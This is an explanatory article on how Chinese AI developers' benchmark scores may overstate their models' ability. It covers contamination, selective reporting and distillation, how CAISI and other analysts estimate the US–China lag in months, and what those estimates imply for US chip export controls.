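# Benchmark inflation in Chinese AI models and the debate over the US–China gap and chip export controls

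## What benchmark inflation is and why it became a policy question in 2025

Benchmark inflation is the amount by which an AI model's published test scores overstate how well it does on comparable tasks that its developer did not prepare it for. It comes up mostly in discussions of Chinese models. Whether the United States should restrict chip sales to China depends partly on how far those models trail the best American ones, and most public estimates of that gap are based on test scores.

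In spring 2026, estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading US models differed by several months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released the model that April. On DeepSeek's published scores, it was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, ran its own tests, including some that developers could not access. It found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's own paper, puts the model's reasoning about 3 to 6 months behind the leaders, rather than two.

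A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Examples include the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, and SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software for the model to fix. Most benchmarks are public, so their questions, and often the answers, are on the web, where developers gather training text. The owners of held-out benchmarks keep the tasks private for this reason.

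V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them. Open weights fall short of open source, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes of an earlier DeepSeek model, which was released under a permissive licence but without its training data. The missing data matters for benchmark inflation because outsiders who have only the weights cannot search the training text for test questions.

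### Chip export controls before R1

Compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most powerful of these chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. The rule applied to a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia therefore designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that kept most of the processing speed of its best products but had slower links.

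A year later, in October 2023, the department dropped the link-speed test and brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip with far less processing power. In December 2024, the department added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more chipmaking tools. In its last week, in mid-January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which extended licensing to most of the world, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Companies had until May to comply, which left the Trump administration to decide whether to keep or scrap the rule.

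### The DeepSeek episode of January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had opened this line with o1-preview in September 2024 and followed it with the full o1 in December. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the company set its scores beside those of the December version of o1:

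| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | contest mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | contest mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming puzzles | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
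| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and programming puzzles, but well behind it in factual recall and code editing. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two models' scores come from different companies' test set-ups. News coverage focused on the benchmarks where R1 did well. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, accurately reported in *Fortune* that R1 matched or exceeded o1 "on several critical benchmarks", but did not mention the benchmarks where it trailed.

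The same article gave the cost as under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on developing o1. That figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report states that this excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of building a cluster of 2,048 such chips. R1's own training cost another $294,000, according to a later revision of *DeepSeek-R1*. The article therefore compared the cost of one training run with the reported cost of developing a whole model.

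The figure was plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, close to the reported 2.8 million, using standard formulas that predict training compute from the size of the model and its training data. DeepSeek had correctly described an efficient but ordinary training run, though readers then misunderstood what the figure measured.

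On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the Nasdaq index lost more than 3%. Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in value, the biggest one-day drop ever for a US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. DeepSeek's free app had already passed ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

Chip controls immediately became part of the debate because they rest on the premise that advanced AI requires large amounts of advanced compute. A Chinese company now appeared to have equalled OpenAI's best released model for a few million dollars, using chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. If that was right, either compute mattered less than Washington had assumed or the controls were failing to keep it from China. That inference depended on both the equal scores and the low cost,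 and both claims were narrower than the headlines suggested. Commentators also had a chance to influence policy, since the diffusion rule was two weeks old and a new administration was in office. By 29 January they had drawn opposite conclusions. The essay posted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by the head of Anthropic, argued that R1 made the controls more important, while Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might be speeding up China's progress.

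### Five things that go by the name of inflation

People who call a score inflated may have any of five things in mind, and only some of them amount to an accusation.

The simplest form of benchmark inflation is false reporting, where a developer publishes a score that its model did not achieve. In September 2024 the head of the American start-up HyperWrite announced results for a model called Reflection 70B that outside testers could not reproduce. A later post-mortem traced part of the excess to a bug in the scoring code. False reporting is dishonest if the developer knows the score is wrong, but this case suggests that a developer may not know. CAISI reran GPQA Diamond on V4 Pro and reproduced DeepSeek's score, which is some evidence against false reporting. This confirms only one of many scores, but it makes it unlikely that DeepSeek invented its results wholesale.

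Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Accidental contamination is careless at worst, but deliberately training on the answers and concealing it is cheating. DeepSeek tried to prevent contamination in R1 by deleting any training text that shared ten consecutive words or word fragments with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. The filter misses paraphrases, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. A later revision adds a check on AIME 2025, an exam written after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of it and o1 80%, whereas R1 had been slightly ahead on the 2024 exam. With 15 questions, five percentage points is less than one question, so the result rules out gross memorisation but is too coarse to detect smaller effects. American developers have the same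 problem. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left that benchmark out of its results.

A developer can also train a model towards a known test without training on its questions. DeepSeek used AIME as its main validation set, which engineers use to decide which training methods to keep, and rewarded the model for solving problems from older mathematics contests. As a result, R1 became very good at contest mathematics, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024 against 39.2% for V3. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, from 42.0% to 49.2%, because DeepSeek had done little of this training on software engineering tasks. This was not dishonest, and the skill is real, but it is a mistake to read the AIME score as a measure of reasoning in general. Meta went further in April 2025, when it entered a version of Llama 4 tuned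 for conversation in a public ranking based on users' votes and released a different version.

Developers also choose which benchmarks to publish. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported 35 benchmarks, on which K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 30 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, meaning tasks in which the model acts through software tools. None tested cybersecurity, long documents or advanced mathematics. In early results on FrontierMath, a set of hard and mostly private mathematics problems, K3 scored below a seven-month-old American model. Moonshot's list can flatter K3 even if every score on it is true. Chinese releases still regularly report parity on a chosen test. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, reports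 74.2% on a software benchmark against 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5. All developers select their results this way, and the practice is closer to marketing than to fraud. It also makes inflation harder to define, since a model that does worse on an omitted cybersecurity test may simply be worse at cybersecurity.

The last of the five is favourable test settings. R1 averages 79.8% on AIME 2024 over single attempts, but scores 86.7% when 64 attempts vote on each answer and 90.0% when a question counts as solved if any one of the 64 is right. Larger token and compute budgets can also raise scores. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and *DeepSeek-V4* attributes V4 Pro's reasoning results to "the expansion of reasoning tokens", which means letting the model write more working. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024,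 and 87.5% with about 172 times the compute. Using a large budget is honest if the developer discloses it, but the score misleads when the rival model had a smaller budget or when ordinary users cannot afford the same one. Tight budgets understate what a model can do. CAISI capped the tokens on its software tests, and notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part for that reason.

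### Two meanings of "behind"

Policy analysts usually convert benchmark scores into a lag in months, which they can define in two ways. The backward-looking lag, which can be measured from past releases, is how long ago the leading models first reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. It is a forecast and, as scaling01 notes, depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI itself speeds up development.

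The two lags can differ even when everyone accepts the scores. Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead on some capability scale and improves steadily by 18 points a year, while the follower improves steadily by 12. The leader was at the follower's present level 6/18 of a year ago, so the backward-looking lag is four months. The follower will reach the leader's present level in 6/12 of a year, so the forward-looking lag is six months. In general, the backward-looking lag is the gap divided by the leader's rate of improvement, and the forward-looking lag is the gap divided by the follower's. An inflated score for the follower shrinks the measured gap and so shortens both lags.

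To measure how far Chinese models lag American ones, an analyst can set thresholds on a benchmark, say at every five percentage points, and count the time between the first American model to cross each threshold and the first Chinese open-weight model to do so. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. The lag is therefore about 4.3 months at any threshold where these were the first two models to cross. R1's lag differs at other thresholds. The full o1 passed 75% on AIME 2024 only in December, and R1 followed within two months. On SimpleQA, R1 scored 30.1%, still below the 38.2% that *DeepSeek-R1* lists for a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, eight months earlier.

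The 4.3 months is a backward-looking lag for January 2025, when R1 reached a level that American models had first reached 4.3 months earlier. It does not measure how far behind DeepSeek was in September 2024. The backward-looking lag for that month would be the time since American models had first done as well as DeepSeek's best model at that point. That calculation uses neither o1-preview's release date nor R1's, and the result could be much longer than 4.3 months.

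Counted forwards from September, the 130 days are the time that passed before DeepSeek released open weights at o1-preview's level, a figure nobody could have known in September. They measure the time between releases, which is not quite the time between the two companies reaching the same capability. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, describes training V3 on the outputs of a model from the R1 series, so DeepSeek had a reasoning model of that family in-house before it released R1. OpenAI also had o1-preview before the public did.

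## How much public scores change the estimated lag

The most detailed public check on a Chinese developer's scores is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in five domains, and fixed its overall suite in advance so that it could not pick tests by their results. Two of the nine were held-out. PortBench, which CAISI wrote, tests whether a model can rebuild a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract visual puzzles, and CAISI used its "semi-private" set, which only a limited number of outside parties may have seen.

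| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 32 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 73 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 44 | 60 | 41 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 74 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 87 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 46 | 63 | – | 79 |
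| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 99 |
| All | IRT ability score | 800 | 999 | 749 | 1260 |

V4 Pro was one point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and slightly ahead of it on four other public tests. On the two held-out tests, it was 16 and 17 points behind. CAISI reproduced the GPQA score that DeepSeek reported, so false reporting cannot explain the near-tie on that test.

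### From scores to months

To combine these results, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for scoring exams. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question together, from the record of right and wrong answers. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

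A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) solves it half the time. The difference θ − δ is the logarithm of the odds of success, so the difference in ability between two models determines the ratio of their odds, which is the same on every task.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro is 460 points below GPT-5.5, so its odds are about 14 times lower (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are then 9/14, or about 0.64 to 1, so it solves the task about 39% of the time. (The V4 evaluation rounds the scale to a tripling every 200 points, which would give 42%.) CAISI estimates the lag by comparing abilities with release dates. V4 Pro's ability is close to that of GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so the estimated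 lag is eight months.

That figure depends on how CAISI weights its tests. It weights all domains equally, and all benchmarks equally within each domain. Among V4 Pro's nine tests, the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their domain, so they count for a fifth each, while PortBench counts for a tenth. The three tests on which V4 Pro is far behind Opus 4.6 therefore carry half the weight, while the three mathematics tests share a fifth. The weighting is reasonable because all the models score near the maximum in mathematics, so those tests barely distinguish them. But an evaluator who cared mostly about mathematics and science would find a much shorter lag.

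DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months, at least for reasoning. CAISI's estimate of eight months is 1.3 to 2.7 times as long, which is a substantial disagreement. DeepSeek's scores imply a lag of only two months, but comparing that figure with CAISI's overstates how far DeepSeek and CAISI disagree, so it doesn't show that inflation hides three-quarters of the lag.

### How much of the difference is inflation

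Part of the disagreement may come from the subjects covered by DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks rather than from the secrecy of CAISI's tests. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public hacking test that DeepSeek's report did not feature. CAISI had seen similar results in late 2025, when Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark, 93% to 92%, but lost on Cybench, another public hacking test, 74% to 40%. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reported that DeepSeek V3.1 showed the largest gaps in hacking and software engineering.

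The results for GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, are another reason for caution. It was within seven points of V4 Pro on all eight tests that CAISI reported for both. Like V4 Pro, it was close to Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and far behind on PortBench. OpenAI may also have trained its small model towards public tests, or PortBench may require an ability that weaker models lack, wherever they were developed. Either way, a drop from a public test to a held-out one is not enough to show that a Chinese developer inflated its scores.

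A cleaner test keeps the subject the same and changes only the questions. The AIME mathematics contest sets new questions every year, and human contestants did slightly better in 2025 than in 2024. In results collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, seven Chinese models scored an average of 21% lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while twelve Western models scored an average of 10% lower. This suggests that Chinese developers had prepared more closely for the older questions than Western developers had, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.09). In a second group's tests, scores fell by 19% for Chinese models and 16% for Western ones, and in a third group's tests they fell by about 11% for both.

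Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is a clearer case of a developer's claim not holding up outside its own tests. The Beijing company placed the model's coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a held-out test, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2, 44% for V4 Pro and 61% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, but was still 12 points behind Opus 4.8. Overall, CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The fall in the estimated lag, from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, is hard to interpret because the July results leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests.

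The broadest comparison of public and private tests, from 2026, covers nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It puts open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, based on about 110 threshold crossings timed as in the R1 example. From mid-2024 onwards, the results are similar for Chinese open-weight models alone. Both lags were shortest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

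Public scores shorten the estimated lag by nearly half in this comparison, which is probably the best single estimate of their effect but still a rough one. Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so the analysts had to judge whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold sooner. They left most of those judgements to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and overruled it in some cases. Several of the public benchmarks rely on developers' self-reported scores. The private set also covers different skills, and all three of its abstract-reasoning tests are private, so here too the effects of subject and secrecy cannot be fully separated.

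### Why published estimates disagree

Most other estimates use scores from either Epoch AI or Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index for comparing new releases and a Progress Index for comparing models over time. In July 2026, scaling01 converted some of these scores into lags, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did so in December.

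| Follower | Scale | Date or period | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model | ECI | average, 2023–2025 | 7 |
| Best open-weight model | ECI | average, January–May 2026 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's suite | April 2026 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's suite | June 2026 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | at announcement, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI (preliminary) | at announcement, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
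| Kimi K3 | Progress Index | when weights came out, July 2026 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | when weights came out, 4 November 2026 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3.1 |

Epoch AI estimated a lag of seven months for Chinese models and four for open-weight models, but it used a different rule for each, so the two figures are not directly comparable. For the Chinese series, it counted back to the last time the leading American model was within one ECI point of the best Chinese one. This lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4. For the open-weight series, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark data. It treated an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those runs. When the data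 cannot separate two models, this rule favours the open one. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher would make the lag six months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the choice of rule probably affects the estimate more than the choice between Chinese and open-weight models.

Kimi K3's lag ranges from about one and a half months to about five because the two indexes measure different things. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average, and scaling01 calculates that agentic work and short coding problems make up 58% of it. The ECI uses a form of IRT that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply it separates models of similar ability, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. The ECI is the better guide to general capability, though scaling01 accepts that the Intelligence Index may be better for judging everyday usefulness. The ECI estimate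 is also too uncertain to justify its decimals. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's May scores, American models first reached the low end of that interval in December 2025 and the high end in April 2026, so the lag could be anywhere from about three months to seven. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put it at at least four months and guessed six.

These lags are all backward-looking. The forward-looking lag is longer because American models have been improving faster on the ECI. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected from the trend in July that Chinese models would match it by March 2027, a lag of 11 months.

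The shortest estimates come from Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline largely on K3's Arena rankings, which put K3 ahead of the best American models in front-end coding. Stanford's AI Index had earlier reported that the top American model led the top Chinese one on Arena by just 2.7%. A percentage of an Arena rating means little, since the scale has no natural zero. At ratings of around 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, which means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That difference is small, but Arena measures which answers people like on the questions they happen to ask, and two models can both satisfy most users while differing greatly on problems that few users pose.

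The estimated lag also depends on the day it is measured. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, as a further-trained version of K3. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index at launch, two points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On the Progress Index, Raschka found it level with Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. By 3 December, 29 days later, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The lag is shortest on the day the follower releases a model. Epoch's daily averages tend to be longer because they include the waiting time between releases.

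Raschka's figures also show that the gap between open and closed models is not just between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro.

### Objections to private tests

Outsiders cannot inspect a private test, so they have to trust whoever runs it. PortBench could contain faulty tasks, or tasks that happen to suit American models, and few people would be able to notice. The best protection is several private tests with different owners, and in the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was longer across private tests from several unconnected groups. Since the Chinese models are open-weight, anyone who doubts the result can also write new questions and test the models on them.

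Poor hosting could also make open-weight models look worse than they are. Owners of private tests often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies to keep their questions away from developers, and these companies' set-ups sometimes contain bugs that lower performance. That could account for some of the 8 to 10 months. It does not explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on graphics chips it controlled and used DeepSeek's recommended settings. Reproducing the GPQA score rules out a gross error, but GPQA is multiple-choice and would not reveal a fault that appears only in long agentic tasks. The token cap on PortBench is a more serious concern. CAISI gave each model one million weighted tokens, and a model that uses more tokens to reach the same answer will run out sooner. CAISI does not report how often models ran out.

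Some of the private tests were more exposed to American companies than to Chinese ones. OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath, and the ARC puzzles pass through developers' servers whenever someone tests a closed model. If this helped American models, it made the lag look longer than it is. The problem is milder for PortBench, where CAISI reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services but runs Chinese ones itself. There is no sign that anyone trained on the questions, and CAISI calls the benchmark uncontaminated. Still, the true lag could be shorter than 8 to 10 months.

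Counting unreleased models, by contrast, would probably lengthen the estimated lag. Anthropic's staff, scaling01 notes, had some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but their American rivals have had more reason to hold theirs back, including worries about misuse. Public release dates are the right ones to use for predicting when anyone will be able to download a model with a given capability, but they probably understate the lead of American laboratories.

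### Who measures the lag

Almost everyone who publishes an estimate has something to gain from it. Chinese developers are selling a product and, increasingly, shares. After K3's success, Moonshot told investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by thezvi. Some American commentators play down Chinese models out of national pride. Others talk them up because they favour open models, want OpenAI and Anthropic to fail, or oppose any regulation that might slow American companies down. People who want an international agreement on AI also gain from the claim that a Chinese model is about to overtake American ones. These motives are a good reason to prefer estimates with a published method, though they don't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

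CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the chip export controls and can cite a long Chinese lag as evidence that they work. When CAISI published its evaluation of V3.1 in September 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's evaluations are more even-handed than his statement. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and it tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics with Z.ai's own prompt, although scores were 5–10% lower without it. Its estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro is also close to what the 17-benchmark comparison found on private tests.

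CAISI's independence has since become less certain. Collin Burns, appointed director in April 2026, left within a week. Sources told *The Washington Post* that the administration had forced him out over his earlier work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research. CAISI did publish a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, but based its estimate of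 the model's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The lags given above for K3 and K3.1 Pro all come from analysts outside government.

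## What the lag shows about chip export controls

Commentators cite the lag both as proof that chip export controls have failed and as proof that they work. The case that they have failed has two premises:

1. Chinese models have caught up with American ones.
2. Working controls would have prevented this.

The case that they work also has two:

1. Chinese models are really eight months behind, and the lag is growing.
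2. The lag exists because Chinese developers are short of compute, and they are short of compute because of the controls.

Benchmark inflation is relevant only to the first premise in each list. Chinese models are 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, so they have not caught up in general capability. It is less clear whether the lag is growing, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two to three months behind on the Progress Index. Neither result shows whether the causal premises are true. Determining the effect of the controls would require comparing the actual lag with what it would have been without them, which no benchmark can measure.

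### Why the lag fell under the controls

Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead when the controls began in October 2022. The lag on Epoch AI's index was 14 months in May 2024 and later fell to a few months. Chinese developers had several ways to get compute, or to manage with less of it, that the controls did not stop, so the smaller lag may not mean that the controls failed.

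Chinese companies bought some of their chips legally, including the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3, so R1's success is little evidence of how well the stricter rules that followed in October 2023 work. They also stockpiled. According to *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, news of the December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory leaked in July, and Chinese firms built up enough stock for the next few years.

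In the largest known leak, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produced about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for a Chinese company acting for Huawei. RAND estimates that the dies gave China as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s, and notes that estimates of smuggling were typically in the tens of thousands of chips. Smuggling has continued, however. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged it at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026.

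Chinese developers could also rent American chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for the development of Kimi K3. Legal chip imports were probably not decisive. Washington agreed in January 2026 to consider sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, but a Commerce Department official told Congress in mid-July, just as K3 appeared, that very few had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

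All this weakens the premise that working controls would have kept Chinese models from catching up, because the controls never fully worked. But this is an awkward defence of the controls, since letting through a million H100s' worth of dies means they failed at their immediate task, whatever a stricter version might achieve. Defenders have to argue that enforcement will improve, but RAND, which supports the controls, called the government's responses to the leaks "too little, too late".

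The case for export controls would be weaker if Chinese developers caught up by finding algorithms that need less compute, because tighter enforcement would then help less. Dario Amodei answered this argument in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year for everyone, so DeepSeek's savings were roughly on trend. American companies can adopt the same methods and run them on more chips.

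### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to a large set of problems and trains its own model to reproduce them. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from a version of DeepSeek's own R1. The resulting model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error, without R1's solutions.

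Distillation can raise benchmark scores by more than it raises general ability, because the student model improves most on the kinds of problem that the developer chose to send to the teacher model. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. But it scored lower than GPT-4o on graduate-level science (33.8% against 49.9%) and programming puzzles (16.9% against 32.9%). It was built from a model specialised in mathematics, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, a developer whose questions resemble public benchmarks can inflate its scores this way without training on any test questions.

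In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, puts the American lead at six to nine months and says it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

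OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* states that the company did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the base model's training data, though some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The revision does not address the later allegations about Claude.

Outsiders cannot easily check those allegations, because Anthropic identified the accounts largely from its own records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. A count of exchanges doesn't show how many answers ended up in training data or how much they helped. In February, Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, yet two months later DeepSeek released V4 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models. But 200 million exchanges is 250 times the number of examples DeepSeek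 needed for its own distilled models, so the later campaigns were large enough to matter.

DeepSeek's own researchers estimated in October that their lag could grow from 3–6 months to 9 if they lost all access to American models, The News International reports. That is broadly consistent with Chhabra's figures, which imply that distillation halves the lag. Both estimates are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, distillation, which chip controls do not directly prevent, explains a good part of why the lag is small.

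### Whether scarce compute causes the lag

The argument that the controls work depends on Chinese developers being short of compute, which they probably are. They go to some trouble to rent chips abroad, and demand at home is growing. But the controls are no longer the only reason for the shortage. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100 and more memory, so the stored chips have more than half as much computing power as the TSMC dies. American companies also spend more on data centres, so they would have an advantage in compute even without the controls.

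A rough calculation converts the lag into a compute disadvantage. If the cost of reaching a given level falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a developer that arrives t years late pays 1/4^t of what the leader paid, or about 40% at eight months. A Chinese developer with 40% of the leader's training budget and equally good methods would therefore be eight months behind. The national difference in compute is much larger. RAND puts the American share at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4, which would correspond to a lag of 16 months.

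The actual lag is about half that. Chinese developers may have concentrated their compute on a few important models, or distillation may have made up the difference. The fourfold figure is also only a guess, and part of it comes from better chips, which the controls are supposed to keep from China. The calculation shows that scarce compute could easily account for an eight-month lag, but not that it does. The lag could also grow just because American developers have sped up.

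### The same lag, opposite policies

Estimates of the lag do not predict people's views on the controls very well. Alec Stapp, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, read CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro as proof that the controls work. Anthropic estimates a similar lag but emphasises how quickly its rivals are catching up, and concludes that the controls should be tighter.

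People who think the lag is short also disagree about the controls. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) accepted that Chinese models were near parity after Kimi K3, but credited the controls with slowing China's expansion. He also told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in June 2025 that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind. He favoured exports and worried that tight rules would let Huawei take foreign markets.

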